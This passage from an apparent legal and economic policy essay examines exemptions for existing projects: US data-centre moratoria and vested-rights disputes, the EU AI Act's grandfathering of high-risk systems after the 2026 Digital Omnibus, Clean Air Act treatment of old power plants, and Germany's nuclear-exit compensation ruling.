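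Exempting one project would therefore have let the rule take effect at every other site in the state. Mills gave two arguments for the exemption. The first was that the project was under contract and had received several permits. This is a reliance argument, and it would apply to any project at the same stage. The second was that the project would bring jobs to a struggling town and, by reusing the mill's buildings, water and electrical systems, avoid the harms that the bill was meant to prevent. This argument resembles Shavell's case for treating existing equipment differently, and it would justify an exemption even if the developer had spent nothing.

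On 12 May, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, voted three to two to bar the start of construction on data centres for up to a year. The developer RCM Hill sued on 27 May for $100 million. Its *Plaintiff’s Original Complaint* (2026) describes a planned 1,235-megawatt data centre and contracts to buy more than 800 acres at about $100,000 an acre. On 4 June, the commissioners voted unanimously to replace the moratorium with a checklist of requirements for developers.

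RCM Hill later dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, a thousandth of what it had demanded. But it could build again, which was probably worth far more than the fees. Its main argument concerned the county's authority rather than compensation, because Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power. A county with clear authority might have held out longer.

The halt had some effect even in three weeks. Shane Brassell, the county's chief elected official, said that some of the less desirable projects had left (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). If he is right, the uncertainty drove them away, while a developer with money for lawyers stayed.

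The threat of a lawsuit can also keep a county from adopting a moratorium. In Forsyth County, North Carolina, a proposed moratorium failed after the county attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle (2026), in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Chowan County, in the same state, adopted one in November by three votes to two, although opponents raised the risk of litigation (Layton (2026), in *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*). Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) that such suits are fairly cheap for developers to bring and costly for local governments to defend. A small county may therefore abandon a moratorium that would have survived in court.

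### How a project earns a vested right

A developer that can't show a halt is illegal may still claim a vested right, a right to finish its project under the old rules. In most states it must show three things.

To be protected from a moratorium, a project first needs a valid permit. Courts usually require one that authorises the particular building, because general zoning only describes what the owner may apply for. A permit that an official issued by mistake, in breach of the rules at the time, normally gives no protection.

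The developer must then have relied on the permit in good faith. Money it spent before receiving the permit counts for little, since the permit can't have caused the spending. Later spending is suspect if the developer knew the rules were about to change, because it may have spent the money to create a claim.

Finally, the spending must be substantial. Courts often leave out the price of the land, which the owner can still use or sell. Some courts compare the remaining spending with the cost of the whole project, while others consider only the amount. The difference matters for data centres, because $10 million may be substantial on its own but less than 1% of the project's cost.

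A developer that proves all three usually wins permission to build rather than a payment. A vested right is therefore a form of grandfathering that courts grant one project at a time. It can be worth much more than the money already spent, because the owner keeps the whole value of the finished project, while the public gets a data centre that the new rule would have prevented.

States differ mainly in how early they protect a project. California is strict. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a developer had spent more than $2 million on grading, roads and drains, but lost because it had no building permit. Virginia, the country's largest data-centre market, accepts some earlier approvals, such as a rezoning for a specific project, if the owner then spends heavily in reliance on them. Washington State protects a developer from the day it files a complete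 building-permit application, even if it has spent almost nothing.

Pennsylvania also judges many development plans by the rules in force when they were filed. On 12 November the planning commission in Bethlehem unanimously approved a data centre that its developers had proposed before the city tightened its zoning in October. The commission's chairman said it had to judge the application by the old ordinance. The developers said they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as they could. The approval came with conditions, and the project still needs state approval of its sewer and stormwater plans.

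A rule that protects projects from the date of application only helps a developer that has filed the right document. The Ohio Supreme Court held in 1960 that an owner's right to a building permit is secure once the owner applies for it. The developer Bristolville 25 relied on that decision after submitting a draft site plan to the village of Lordstown in October 2025, about two weeks before the village banned data centres. On 20 October 2026 the court unanimously ruled against the developer. Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026) explains that village officials had to approve a site plan before a developer could apply for a zoning permit, so Bristolville's draft plan did not count as a permit application.

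Local governments have some control over when a developer's rights begin. A village that adds a review before the formal application has more time to change the rules without owing the developer anything.

### Trenton and Chatham County

Prologis has a much stronger claim in Trenton than Bristolville had in Lordstown. The city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres in the relevant industrial district, began approving the project that September, and issued a zoning certificate in December. A neighbour appealed against the site plan in April 2026, but the city kept issuing permits, and the appeal failed in June.

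The timing of the spending also helps Prologis. In August its project company told the Ohio Supreme Court that it had already spent $38 million, according to The Times Leader's *Court allows construction company to argue for data center* (2026). That is about 90% of the $42 million it now cites, and the company spent it before the court ordered the city on 1 September to put the ban to voters (Kasler, *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters*, 2026). Opponents could argue that some of the spending came after their petition drive began, but even without the last few million dollars, a judge would still have substantial spending to consider.

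*Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reported that construction continued after the vote. On 19 November residents asked to join the lawsuit, arguing that the city and Prologis "share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*). Their suspicion is understandable because the city had approved the project, but in August the city opposed the developer's request to take part in the ballot case. A settlement like Hill County's would let the project proceed even though about 80% of voters supported the ban.

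Eco TIP West planned a 750-megawatt data centre, including cryptocurrency mining, on land zoned for heavy industry in Chatham County. The county adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026 and refused to exempt the project. In its *Complaint* (2026), the company said it had spent more than $11 million and held a zoning permit confirming that it could build a data centre there without special permission.

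The county produced the letter, headed "Zoning Interpretation", within two days of a formal request. The company's lawyer had written that the project would lose its place in the electricity supplier's queue without a letter by 5.30 that afternoon. The company had been spending on the project since 2022, so much of the $11 million was probably spent before the letter. To cover that earlier spending, the company also relied on previous county and state approvals.

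The company had two further arguments under North Carolina law. The state's moratorium statute, as the company described it, exempts projects on which the owner has spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on an earlier approval. A separate "permit choice" law lets an applicant keep the rules that applied when it filed, and Eco TIP West had a site plan pending.

A state judge has since exempted the project from the halt, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The exemption is easier to defend than the hurried letter suggests, because the county had rezoned the site in 2018 to attract large industrial employers and the state had certified it as ready for development. Logue's argument for keeping promises that attract investment applies more directly here than to a company that only bought land where the law allowed data centres. But the county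 had invited industry in general and had not promised that data centres would always qualify.

A developer that is unclear about what right it holds may lose before a court considers the moratorium. DC BLOX sued Nashville in August over a moratorium that blocked its planned data centre beside the city zoo, claiming violations of due process and equal protection. A federal judge dismissed the suit, partly because the company was inconsistent about the kind of property interest it claimed (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, describes the case as largely dismissed. The judge dismissed it without prejudice, so DC BLOX may be able to file an improved complaint.

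### Why a place in the queue usually earns nothing

A place in a grid queue can be worth a lot of money, as the rush for the Chatham letter showed. But it rarely creates a vested right, because nobody has yet promised to supply the power, and the developer may have paid for little more than a study and a deposit.

There is also a practical reason not to protect places in the connection queue. Texas could not connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to a grid that has never supplied a fifth of that. If each request carried a right to connect under the old rules, new rules would have almost no effect for years. Developers would also have reason to request connections for sites they might never use.

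The Texas audit therefore falls mainly on projects with the weakest legal claims. Linklaters notes that it does not affect operating data centres. ERCOT postponed a set of decisions on queued projects that were due on 7 August. According to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026), it was unclear whether a project could proceed after passing its own audit or would have to wait for all the others. A developer with a signed connection agreement would have a stronger claim because it could rely on a contract.

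Asking officials to act faster has not worked much better. A judge in Hood County, Texas, dismissed a suit by developers who wanted automatic approval of two proposed data centres (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). In August, Pennsylvania's governor removed every data centre from a programme for faster permits, including projects the state had already admitted.

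### When a temporary halt is a taking

A developer without a vested right could still ask for compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The main obstacle is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). In 1981 the agency that controls building around Lake Tahoe began two successive moratoria, which stopped most new construction for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that the *Lucas* rule for total losses should apply because they had lost all use of their land during that time.

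The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It reasoned that a halt removes only part of a property's useful life, and that the land will normally recover its value when the halt ends. Courts should therefore apply the *Penn Central* factors instead of treating every halt as a taking. The majority said that a halt of more than a year deserves special scepticism, but set no maximum length. In dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist pointed out that the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years.

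Under *Penn Central*, most developers would struggle to show a large enough loss. Suppose a project will be worth $1 billion on the day construction is allowed to start, and investors require a return of 10% a year. A one-year halt lowers its present value by about $91 million, or 9%. A three-year halt lowers it by about 25%, and the Supreme Court has refused compensation for losses of 75%.

The loss may be larger if the developer loses its tenant or its place in the queue because of the delay. RCM Hill, for example, argued that the Hill County halt might keep it from meeting the state's conditions for requesting a grid connection. But a court might treat a lost tenant like the lost steel order in *Omnia*, as business the government frustrated but did not take.

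Halts can also last longer than officials first announce. Lordstown replaced its ban with a six-month moratorium in January 2026 and then extended it to the end of the year. By then the village will have kept new data centres out for more than 13 months. Each extension strengthens a takings claim somewhat, though the Tahoe owners lost their case after waiting more than twice as long.

### Where each measure draws its line

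The harm to investors depends heavily on how far along a project must be for a measure to spare it. The table lists the measures roughly from harshest to mildest.

| Measure | What it stops | What it spares |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin bill, introduced | Operation of sites of 100 MW or more, existing ones included, until they meet conditions | Smaller sites |
| New York bill, not signed | Siting, construction and opening of new sites above 20 MW | Sites already operating |
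| Trenton charter amendment | Construction above 25 MW; Prologis disputes that it covers permitted projects | Smaller sites |
| Maine bill, vetoed | New applications for sites of 20 MW or more, even if the project already has some permits | Projects that need no further approval |
| Texas directive | Projects waiting for grid approval | Operating sites |
| Lordstown ban | Proposed sites, including those with a plan under review | Existing sites and those under construction |
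| Charlotte moratorium | New development for 150 days | Projects already approved |
| Bethlehem zoning change | Applications filed later that do not meet the new rules | Applications filed earlier |

*Data center pause highlights growth debate* (Fahey, 2026) describes Charlotte's exemption for approved projects. The exemption avoids most disputes like Trenton's because nobody has to measure spending or judge good faith, but the city gives up control over those projects. New York's executive order also avoids some of these disputes because it suspends permits the state has yet to issue and does not cancel existing ones.

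An operating site may still lose the chance to grow. Durham County's nine-month halt covers the expansion of existing data centres beyond 100,000 square feet as well as new ones, according to Jones (2026), in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*. Residents wanted the county to remove the exemption for smaller buildings, while a foundation representing local companies asked to keep it. Haw River Assembly (2026) objects, in *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption*, that floor area is a poor guide to water use. As with the H20, companies can design around a limit on the wrong quantity, here by fitting more powerful equipment into a smaller building.

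### The rush to qualify

Any cutoff for exempting projects from a moratorium gives developers a reason to meet it before the rule changes. They will file early if the exemption depends on the filing date, or start construction early if it depends on whether building has begun. Protecting projects' places in the queue for power would encourage developers to submit more requests.

These responses have different costs. Suppose a finished data centre would earn $200 million more than it costs to build, and there is a 50% chance of a ban. For a speculative developer with a 10% chance of finding a tenant, protection from the ban is worth $10 million. It would pay $1 million to file an application, but it would not put $40 million into foundations, because a 90% chance of losing that money is an expected loss of $36 million. A developer with a 90% chance of finding a tenant would start building,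 because protection is worth $90 million to it and its expected loss on the foundations is only $4 million.

Exempting projects by filing date protects many that may never be built, while exempting them by money already spent mostly protects serious ones. But a spending test also encourages developers to clear land and pour concrete before anybody needs the building. If the ban is justified, this makes the damage harder to undo.

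The law firm WilmerHale already recommends that clients obtain key permits and document the money they spend in reliance on them, in case a government later imposes a halt. The advice shows that developers know about the incentive, but not how many have acted on it.

The individual cases provide only weak evidence of a rush. Bristolville filed in Lordstown two weeks before the ban, but it had bought the land eight months earlier, and the village told it about the pending ban only the day after it filed. Eco TIP West hurried to get its zoning letter because of the electricity supplier's deadline, almost three months before Chatham's commissioners first publicly discussed a moratorium. Prologis kept building in Trenton as the vote approached, but a developer with permits and a construction schedule would normally do that anyway. Better evidence would be a count of applications in the weeks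 between the announcement of a halt and its start, compared with the same weeks in places that had no halt.

Governments act as if they expect a rush of applications. Chatham's commissioners added the moratorium to their agenda at the start of a meeting on 20 January and adopted it 22 days later. According to Eco TIP West, they chose the earliest date that met the legal notice requirements and that all of them could attend. The company complains that this kept it out of the discussion. But a long public debate would have given other developers time to file applications, and the state's permit-choice law might have let some of them stay under the old rules.

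The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra*. It argued that if governments had to pay for every temporary halt, they would either rush their planning or stop using halts, and owners would hurry to build before a plan was ready. Exemptions for projects already under way can cause the same rush to build when officials announce a halt long before it starts. A government could reduce the rush by exempting only projects that had qualified by the day of the announcement, but developers who were about to qualify anyway would lose their protection without warning.

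## The EU AI Act's exemption for existing systems, and a warning from US power plants

An exemption for a half-built data centre covers only that building. But the European Union's AI Act exempts existing software, and the maker can keep selling new copies of it after the rules begin.

The Act, in force since August 2024, places heavy duties on providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Others form part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. Providers must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether a system meets these requirements.

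In July 2026 EU lawmakers amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and rewrote part of Article 111, which governs systems already on the market.

### What Article 111 exempts

The amended article exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless they later undergo "significant changes" in their design. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The table shows the main dates, which also appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

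| What is already on the market | Cut-off for relief | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As above | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI in certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
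| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic content, for the duty to mark it | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Nudification apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

Only the first two rows list relief with no end date. Everything else in the table has a deadline, including general-purpose models, which are the large models that other companies build products on. A hiring tool can therefore stay exempt while the model inside it has to comply.

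Recital 39 of the amending regulation makes the exemption broader than it first appears. According to the recital, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may keep selling others of the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. Recitals give the reasons for a law and are not binding by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret its articles (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A vendor with a single customer on 1 December 2027 could therefore sign up thousands more in 2028. A comparable exemption in Trenton would have let Prologis build copies of its data centre across the city.

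The drafting is also unclear, because Article 111 refers to the date on which Chapter III of the Act applies, but parts of that chapter start on different dates, including one in August 2025. Recital 39 uses the phrase "relevant provisions", so the sensible reading is that Article 111 means the date on which the high-risk duties start for the kind of system in question.

### How the delay widened the exemption

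The original Act exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. The amendment ties the cut-off to the start of the duties, so postponing the duties also lets more systems qualify for the exemption. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes this as an extension of the grandfathering clause.

Stand-alone systems got 16 more months to qualify for the exemption. Systems in regulated products got 24 more, although lawmakers postponed the rules for them by only 12, because the original cut-off was a year before those rules were due to apply.

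Under the original Act, a hiring tool released in January 2027 would have had to comply with the high-risk duties from its release. The amended Act exempts it from those duties until December 2027, and afterwards too unless its design changes significantly, so a 16-month delay can become a permanent exemption. If lawmakers had postponed the duties but left the cut-off at August 2026, the tool would have had to comply from December 2027.

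The final deadline for public authorities' systems did not move. Those systems originally had four years between the start of the duties and that deadline, and the stand-alone ones now have two years and eight months.

According to Recital 40, the rules were delayed because technical standards were late, several countries had not set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) reports that the European Commission first proposed linking the start date to the arrival of standards, but that Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

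### Watermarks and nudification apps

Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to do so. Recital 38 justifies the four months as time to adapt without disrupting the market. The Commission had proposed six months.

A ban on nudification apps took effect on the same day. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and a companion ban covers child sexual abuse material. The regulation came into force on 27 July, so makers had 128 days before the ban took effect. Providers of image generators had about as long to comply after their own duty began, but that duty had been in the Act since 2024.

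The ban is narrower than its nickname suggests. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not sell a system intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maker of a general image generator can comply by adding filters, so it pays for the filters and perhaps loses a few customers, while the maker of an app built only to undress people in photographs loses the whole business.

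Much of the difference in treatment comes from how much harm each product does if it stays on the market. A nudification app injures identifiable people every month it remains available, and it brings little benefit that a government should protect. On Kaplow's reasoning, exempting existing apps would also reward the companies that moved first. A missing watermark does less harm, and a provider that runs its system centrally can add one for all its users at once, so a short grace period is enough.

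Hiring tools are harder to judge. A bad one may reject thousands of qualified people, but a good one is useful, and employers could not replace every tool on the same day. These are reasons to give vendors time, but not to make the exemption permanent.

Shavell's argument for sparing durable equipment applies to only some of the high-risk duties. Rebuilding an old tool with better training data may cost more than the improvement is worth. But monitoring a tool's results is a recurring task that costs about the same for old and new tools. Article 111 exempts old tools from both duties. An exempt hiring tool may also never have had a safeguard comparable to the working scrubber in Shavell's factory.

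### When a monthly update ends the exemption

Suppose that on 15 November 2027 a vendor starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants, and updates it every month. The Act lists recruitment as high-risk, so the tool needs the exemption to avoid the duties that begin 17 days later, on 2 December. Changes the vendor makes before then do not affect whether the tool qualifies.

After that, the outcome depends on which changes count as significant. *Recital 177* of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

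The definition fits an exempt tool badly because the tool has never had a conformity assessment. Regulators will need some other baseline, such as the technical records the vendor held on 2 December 2027.

Schnurr works through several changes to a hiring tool that has passed an assessment. He wrote for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These three companies supported or contributed to the series. The table adapts his cases to the exempt tool and adds a security patch. The last column is a judgement, because he wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines.

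| Update in 2028 | Effect | Is the tool still exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| January: security patch | Rankings stay the same | Yes |
| February: retraining on the past year's applications | Results may shift between demographic groups | Unclear |
| March: customer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings | Different people get interviews, with no new code | Probably |
| April: vendor swaps in a newer language model | Accuracy changes markedly | Probably not |
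| May: tool starts to score video interviews | New function and new kind of data | Almost certainly not |
| June: tool also ranks employees for promotion | New purpose, listed separately in the Act | Probably not |

The June case shows a gap in the Act's wording. Recital 177 mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", while Article 111 mentions only design. A vendor could therefore argue that offering the same software for promotions doesn't change its design. A court would probably reject this argument, since the definition of a substantial modification covers purpose, but Article 111 could have avoided the question by mentioning purpose too.

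Software that scores candidates' videos may also fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces if it infers their emotions. The ban applies regardless of the system's age.

The monthly retraining matters most because it will recur. The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats systems that keep learning after release more leniently, and Schnurr explains that changes do not count if the provider set them out in advance in its conformity assessment. The exempt vendor has no such assessment, but it could write a broad plan for updates into its own records before December 2027 and ask regulators to accept that instead.

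Small changes also add up. Suppose each monthly update changes the result for 2% of the applicants whose results had not changed before. No single update looks significant, but after two years the tool would treat about 38% of applicants differently from the version sold in 2027. If each update is compared only with the previous month's version, the exemption could last indefinitely. Comparing it with the version in use on 2 December 2027 would eventually end the exemption. This second comparison fits the article better, because the article's test is whether the system has changed "as from that date".

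A customer can also end the exemption, at least for itself. Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A retailer that feeds its own staff records into the tool might take on a provider's full duties, while the vendor's other customers keep the exemption.

The exemption may also discourage useful repairs. If the vendor discovers that its tool marks down older applicants, retraining could correct the bias but end the exemption. EU product safety guidance, as Schnurr summarizes it, treats a change as substantial when it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. By that standard, a repair that only lowers risk could count as maintenance and leave the exemption in place. The vendor would still have to show that the repair did nothing else.

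### The charge of a loophole

humanxai (2026), a website on AI policy, argues that the exemption rewards companies for deploying systems before December 2027, especially where compliance costs most. It says that a hiring tool released before then may stay outside the Act indefinitely.

The EU's data-protection authorities objected to exempting existing systems in 2021, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. In January 2026 they recalled that objection and warned that the delay could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. But they accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective", in the words of a summary on dataprotection.ro.

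Qualifying is easy for a software vendor. A data-centre developer may have to pour concrete to secure an exemption, but a vendor needs only one lawful release, which can be free of charge if it is made in the course of business. The condition that the design must not change limits the rush to release early. A company that releases a half-finished tool in November 2027 gains little, because finishing it would probably end the exemption. The incentive is strongest for mature products that vendors were already planning to release in early 2028.

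The official reasons support a delay better than a permanent exemption. Without standards, nobody knows exactly how to comply, so it makes sense to wait. Once the standards exist, vendors of old tools can read them as easily as newcomers can. Recital 177 also cites continuity and legal certainty. A later deadline would protect continuity, as it does for public authorities, and a fixed date would be more certain than a test that depends on whether an update is "significant".

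EU law does not appear to require such generous treatment either. Its principle of legitimate expectations mainly protects people who have received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from the authorities. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted an EU payment to stop producing milk for five years. When he wanted to resume, the authorities refused him a production quota because he had produced no milk in the year they used to calculate it. The Court of Justice ruled for him because the EU had encouraged him to stop production and then held it against him. He was in a similar position to the investor Logue would protect, who responds to a tax break.

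A company that merely sells a lawful product has a much weaker claim. The Court has repeatedly held that traders cannot count on the law staying the same when EU institutions have discretion to change it, and a prudent trader should prepare for changes it can foresee. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 will have had more than three years' notice of the high-risk duties.

The exemption itself could strengthen that claim. If lawmakers decide in 2029 to end it, vendors will point out that the EU told them they could keep selling unchanged systems. A court would probably still allow the change, but it might expect a transitional period. Setting an end date at the start would have been simpler.

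### How exemptions kept old power plants running

American clean-air law shows what can happen when an exemption has no end date. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission standards for new and modified power plants, and Congress added a permit system for them in 1977. From 1979, federal standards effectively required new coal plants to have scrubbers. Older plants still had to meet state limits, but these were usually looser. Lawmakers expected the older plants to wear out and close.

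The rules gave owners a reason to postpone replacing old plants. Suppose an old plant costs $50 million a year to run, and that cost rises by $2 million each year. A replacement would cost $60 million a year, including construction, so the owner replaces the old plant after five years. If the replacement must also have a scrubber that costs $10 million a year, the owner waits ten years.

Total pollution can rise at first. Suppose the old plant emits 30,000 tonnes a year, a new one without a scrubber 20,000 and a new one with a scrubber 4,000. Over the first ten years, the owner emits 250,000 tonnes without the scrubber rule and 300,000 tonnes with it. After that, the rule saves 16,000 tonnes a year, so it takes a little over three more years to offset the extra 50,000 tonnes. A longer delay or a weaker standard for new plants would make the rule take longer to reduce total pollution.

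Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) tested this idea in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, using data on 44 privately owned electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated three linked equations, for the age of a utility's equipment, its spending on regulation and its emissions. The equations are linked because each of these can affect the others. For example, old equipment pollutes more, and heavy pollution may attract stricter regulation.

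The study found that regulation raised the average age of the equipment by roughly three years. This ageing did not cause a statistically significant increase in emissions. The study therefore supports the claim that stricter rules for new plants delay replacement, but not the claim that they made the air dirtier in those years.

The period also limits what the study can show. It included two oil shocks, high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity, all of which discouraged building, and a statistical model can only partly allow for them. The data end in 1983, when the oldest exemptions had lasted little more than a decade, so they don't include the later effect of plants that ran for another thirty years.

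The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. These figures show how much pollution a rule can miss when it concentrates on new plants, though they do not prove that the exemption kept the old units open, since cheap coal and paid-off equipment also helped.

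The economist Robert Stavins reviewed evidence from several industries in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) and concluded that holding new equipment to stricter rules slows the replacement of old equipment and raises the cost of reducing pollution. Howard Gruenspecht estimated in 1982 that stricter standards for new cars could increase some emissions for several years, because drivers would keep their old cars longer.

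### The dispute over "modification"

An old plant was supposed to lose its favourable treatment if the owner modified it in a way that increased emissions. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement did not count as modifications. Owners therefore had reason to describe large projects as routine, and the government spent decades arguing with them about whether they were.

In the late 1980s Wisconsin Electric planned to replace major parts of a coal plant, whose units dated from 1935 to 1950, so that the units could run well beyond their planned retirement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that work on this scale was not routine, and in 1990 a federal appeals court agreed. The test was based on the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. It was flexible, but it left owners unsure whether smaller projects counted as routine.

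In 1999 the government began suing utilities over projects that some of them had carried out many years earlier. American Electric Power settled in 2007 and agreed to spend an estimated $4.6 billion on pollution controls. A case against Duke Energy began in 2000, reached the Supreme Court in 2007 and was settled only in 2015.

In 2003 the EPA tried to replace the test with a rule that would have treated replacing equipment as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the value of the whole unit. An owner might have rebuilt most of a plant through several projects, much as a vendor might rebuild a hiring tool through monthly updates. A federal court struck the rule down in 2006 because the statute covered "any physical change" that increased emissions.

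Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, criticise how this system developed. The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants running, and a loose reading of "modification" let them do so for much longer than Congress had expected. On this view, the rule for when an exemption ends matters as much as the exemption itself.

A strict trigger can also discourage improvements. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) found that the permit rules discouraged manufacturing plants in New York State from modifying their equipment and did little to hasten the closure of dirty plants. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that tougher enforcement reduced investment in coal plants at risk of losing their exemption, but detected no effect on emissions. Both results support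 the worry about the biased hiring tool, because some owners will leave an old design alone when any improvement might bring the full set of duties.

Congress partly solved the problem in 1990 by capping total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, including old ones, and letting owners trade permits. It still protected earlier investment by giving existing plants most of the permits for free. But an owner could make money by cutting pollution at an old plant and selling the spare permits.

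### Where the comparison breaks down

Coal plants can run for fifty years or more, but a hiring tool may need a new underlying model within two years because suppliers withdraw old models, customers demand new features and job markets change. If regulators treat a change of model as significant, most exemptions for such tools will end on their own before 2030. If they treat it as routine, a tool could remain exempt even after every part of the original product has been replaced.

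Competition also pushes out old software faster than old power plants. Electricity from an old plant is as useful to customers as electricity from a new one, but employers can see when a hiring tool has fallen behind. Some employers will also prefer a tool that has passed the EU's assessment, because they could face discrimination claims over one that has not.

The EU's exemption is more generous than the American one in another respect. An exempt power plant could produce only as much as its boilers allowed, and its owner could not build a second plant under the same exemption. Software does not wear out, and Recital 39 lets a provider sell any number of new copies. A cheap, unchanged tool could therefore keep gaining customers even after better ones appeared.

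The power-plant evidence applies best to AI inside long-lasting equipment. A hospital may use a scanner for ten years or more, and the manufacturer may prefer not to change software that works. If it leaves the software unchanged, a scanner model first sold in July 2028 could stay exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties until the late 2030s, though the EU's medical device rules would still apply.

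## Germany's nuclear and coal exits: paying owners to close

American law let the owners of old power plants keep running them. Germany set closing dates for its nuclear and coal plants and paid several of the owners. The nuclear payments followed a court ruling about which expectations deserve protection, while the coal payments came from negotiations and auctions.

### An extension that lasted a few months

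A 2002 law, based on an agreement with the industry, gave each German reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce. The allowances assumed a working life of 32 years but set no closing date, and owners could transfer them to newer reactors. In late 2010 a new government increased the allowances by enough to keep the reactors running for another 12 years on average.

The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan began on 11 March 2011, and within five days the German government announced a nuclear moratorium. A law that took effect that August cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates, the last in 2022, without offering the owners any compensation. Eight reactors lost the right to produce power immediately.

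Three of the four big nuclear companies, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, challenged the nuclear exit law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) largely upheld it. The court ruled that the law was not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the companies' property. But German law requires restrictions on property to be proportionate, and a lack of compensation can make them disproportionate. The court could therefore uphold the closures and still order relief for part of the loss.

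The court ordered no compensation for the cancelled extension, which was by far the largest loss. The extra allowances came to more than 1,804 terawatt-hours (TWh), almost twice what remained of the companies' 2002 allowances. But the companies had done nothing to earn the extra allowances, and had held them too briefly to reorganise their businesses around them.

The owners objected that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, so the government was contradicting itself. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that lawmakers may respond to a change in public fear when a technology carries a tiny chance of an enormous accident. It added that a change in political values alone often does not justify a sudden reversal that devalues protected investments. By this reasoning, a government could restrict advanced AI after an accident abroad without proving that its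 own companies' systems had become more dangerous.

### The losses that required relief

The court treated the 2002 allowances differently because they were transition relief. Until then owners could run their reactors indefinitely, and lawmakers granted the allowances so that owners could recover their investment and make a reasonable profit before closing. The court held that a government may withdraw such relief early only if it expects that keeping its promise would seriously harm the public, and that a new opinion about the risk is not enough.

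The closing dates left Vattenfall with about 46 TWh that it could not produce in its own reactors, and RWE with 36 to 42 TWh. They could offer this surplus only to the other two companies, E.ON and EnBW, which had spare capacity and could largely dictate the price. Honouring the allowances in full would have done little to slow the exit, because the unusable amounts equalled about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with the 262 years' worth that the 2002 law had allowed in total.

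The court also required relief for money owners had spent on their reactors because of the extension. This covered only spending between 28 October 2010, when parliament passed the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. Parliament had encouraged companies to invest, and they did not have to expect it to reverse itself before the next election.

Companies that had invested earlier because of the governing parties' plans or the draft law had done so at their own risk. The court explained that a bill can weaken trust in the existing law, but that trust in a new law can arise only once parliament has voted for it. Under this test, a developer that starts a data centre because ministers have promised looser rules would have no protection until those rules passed.

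### A failed remedy and a settlement

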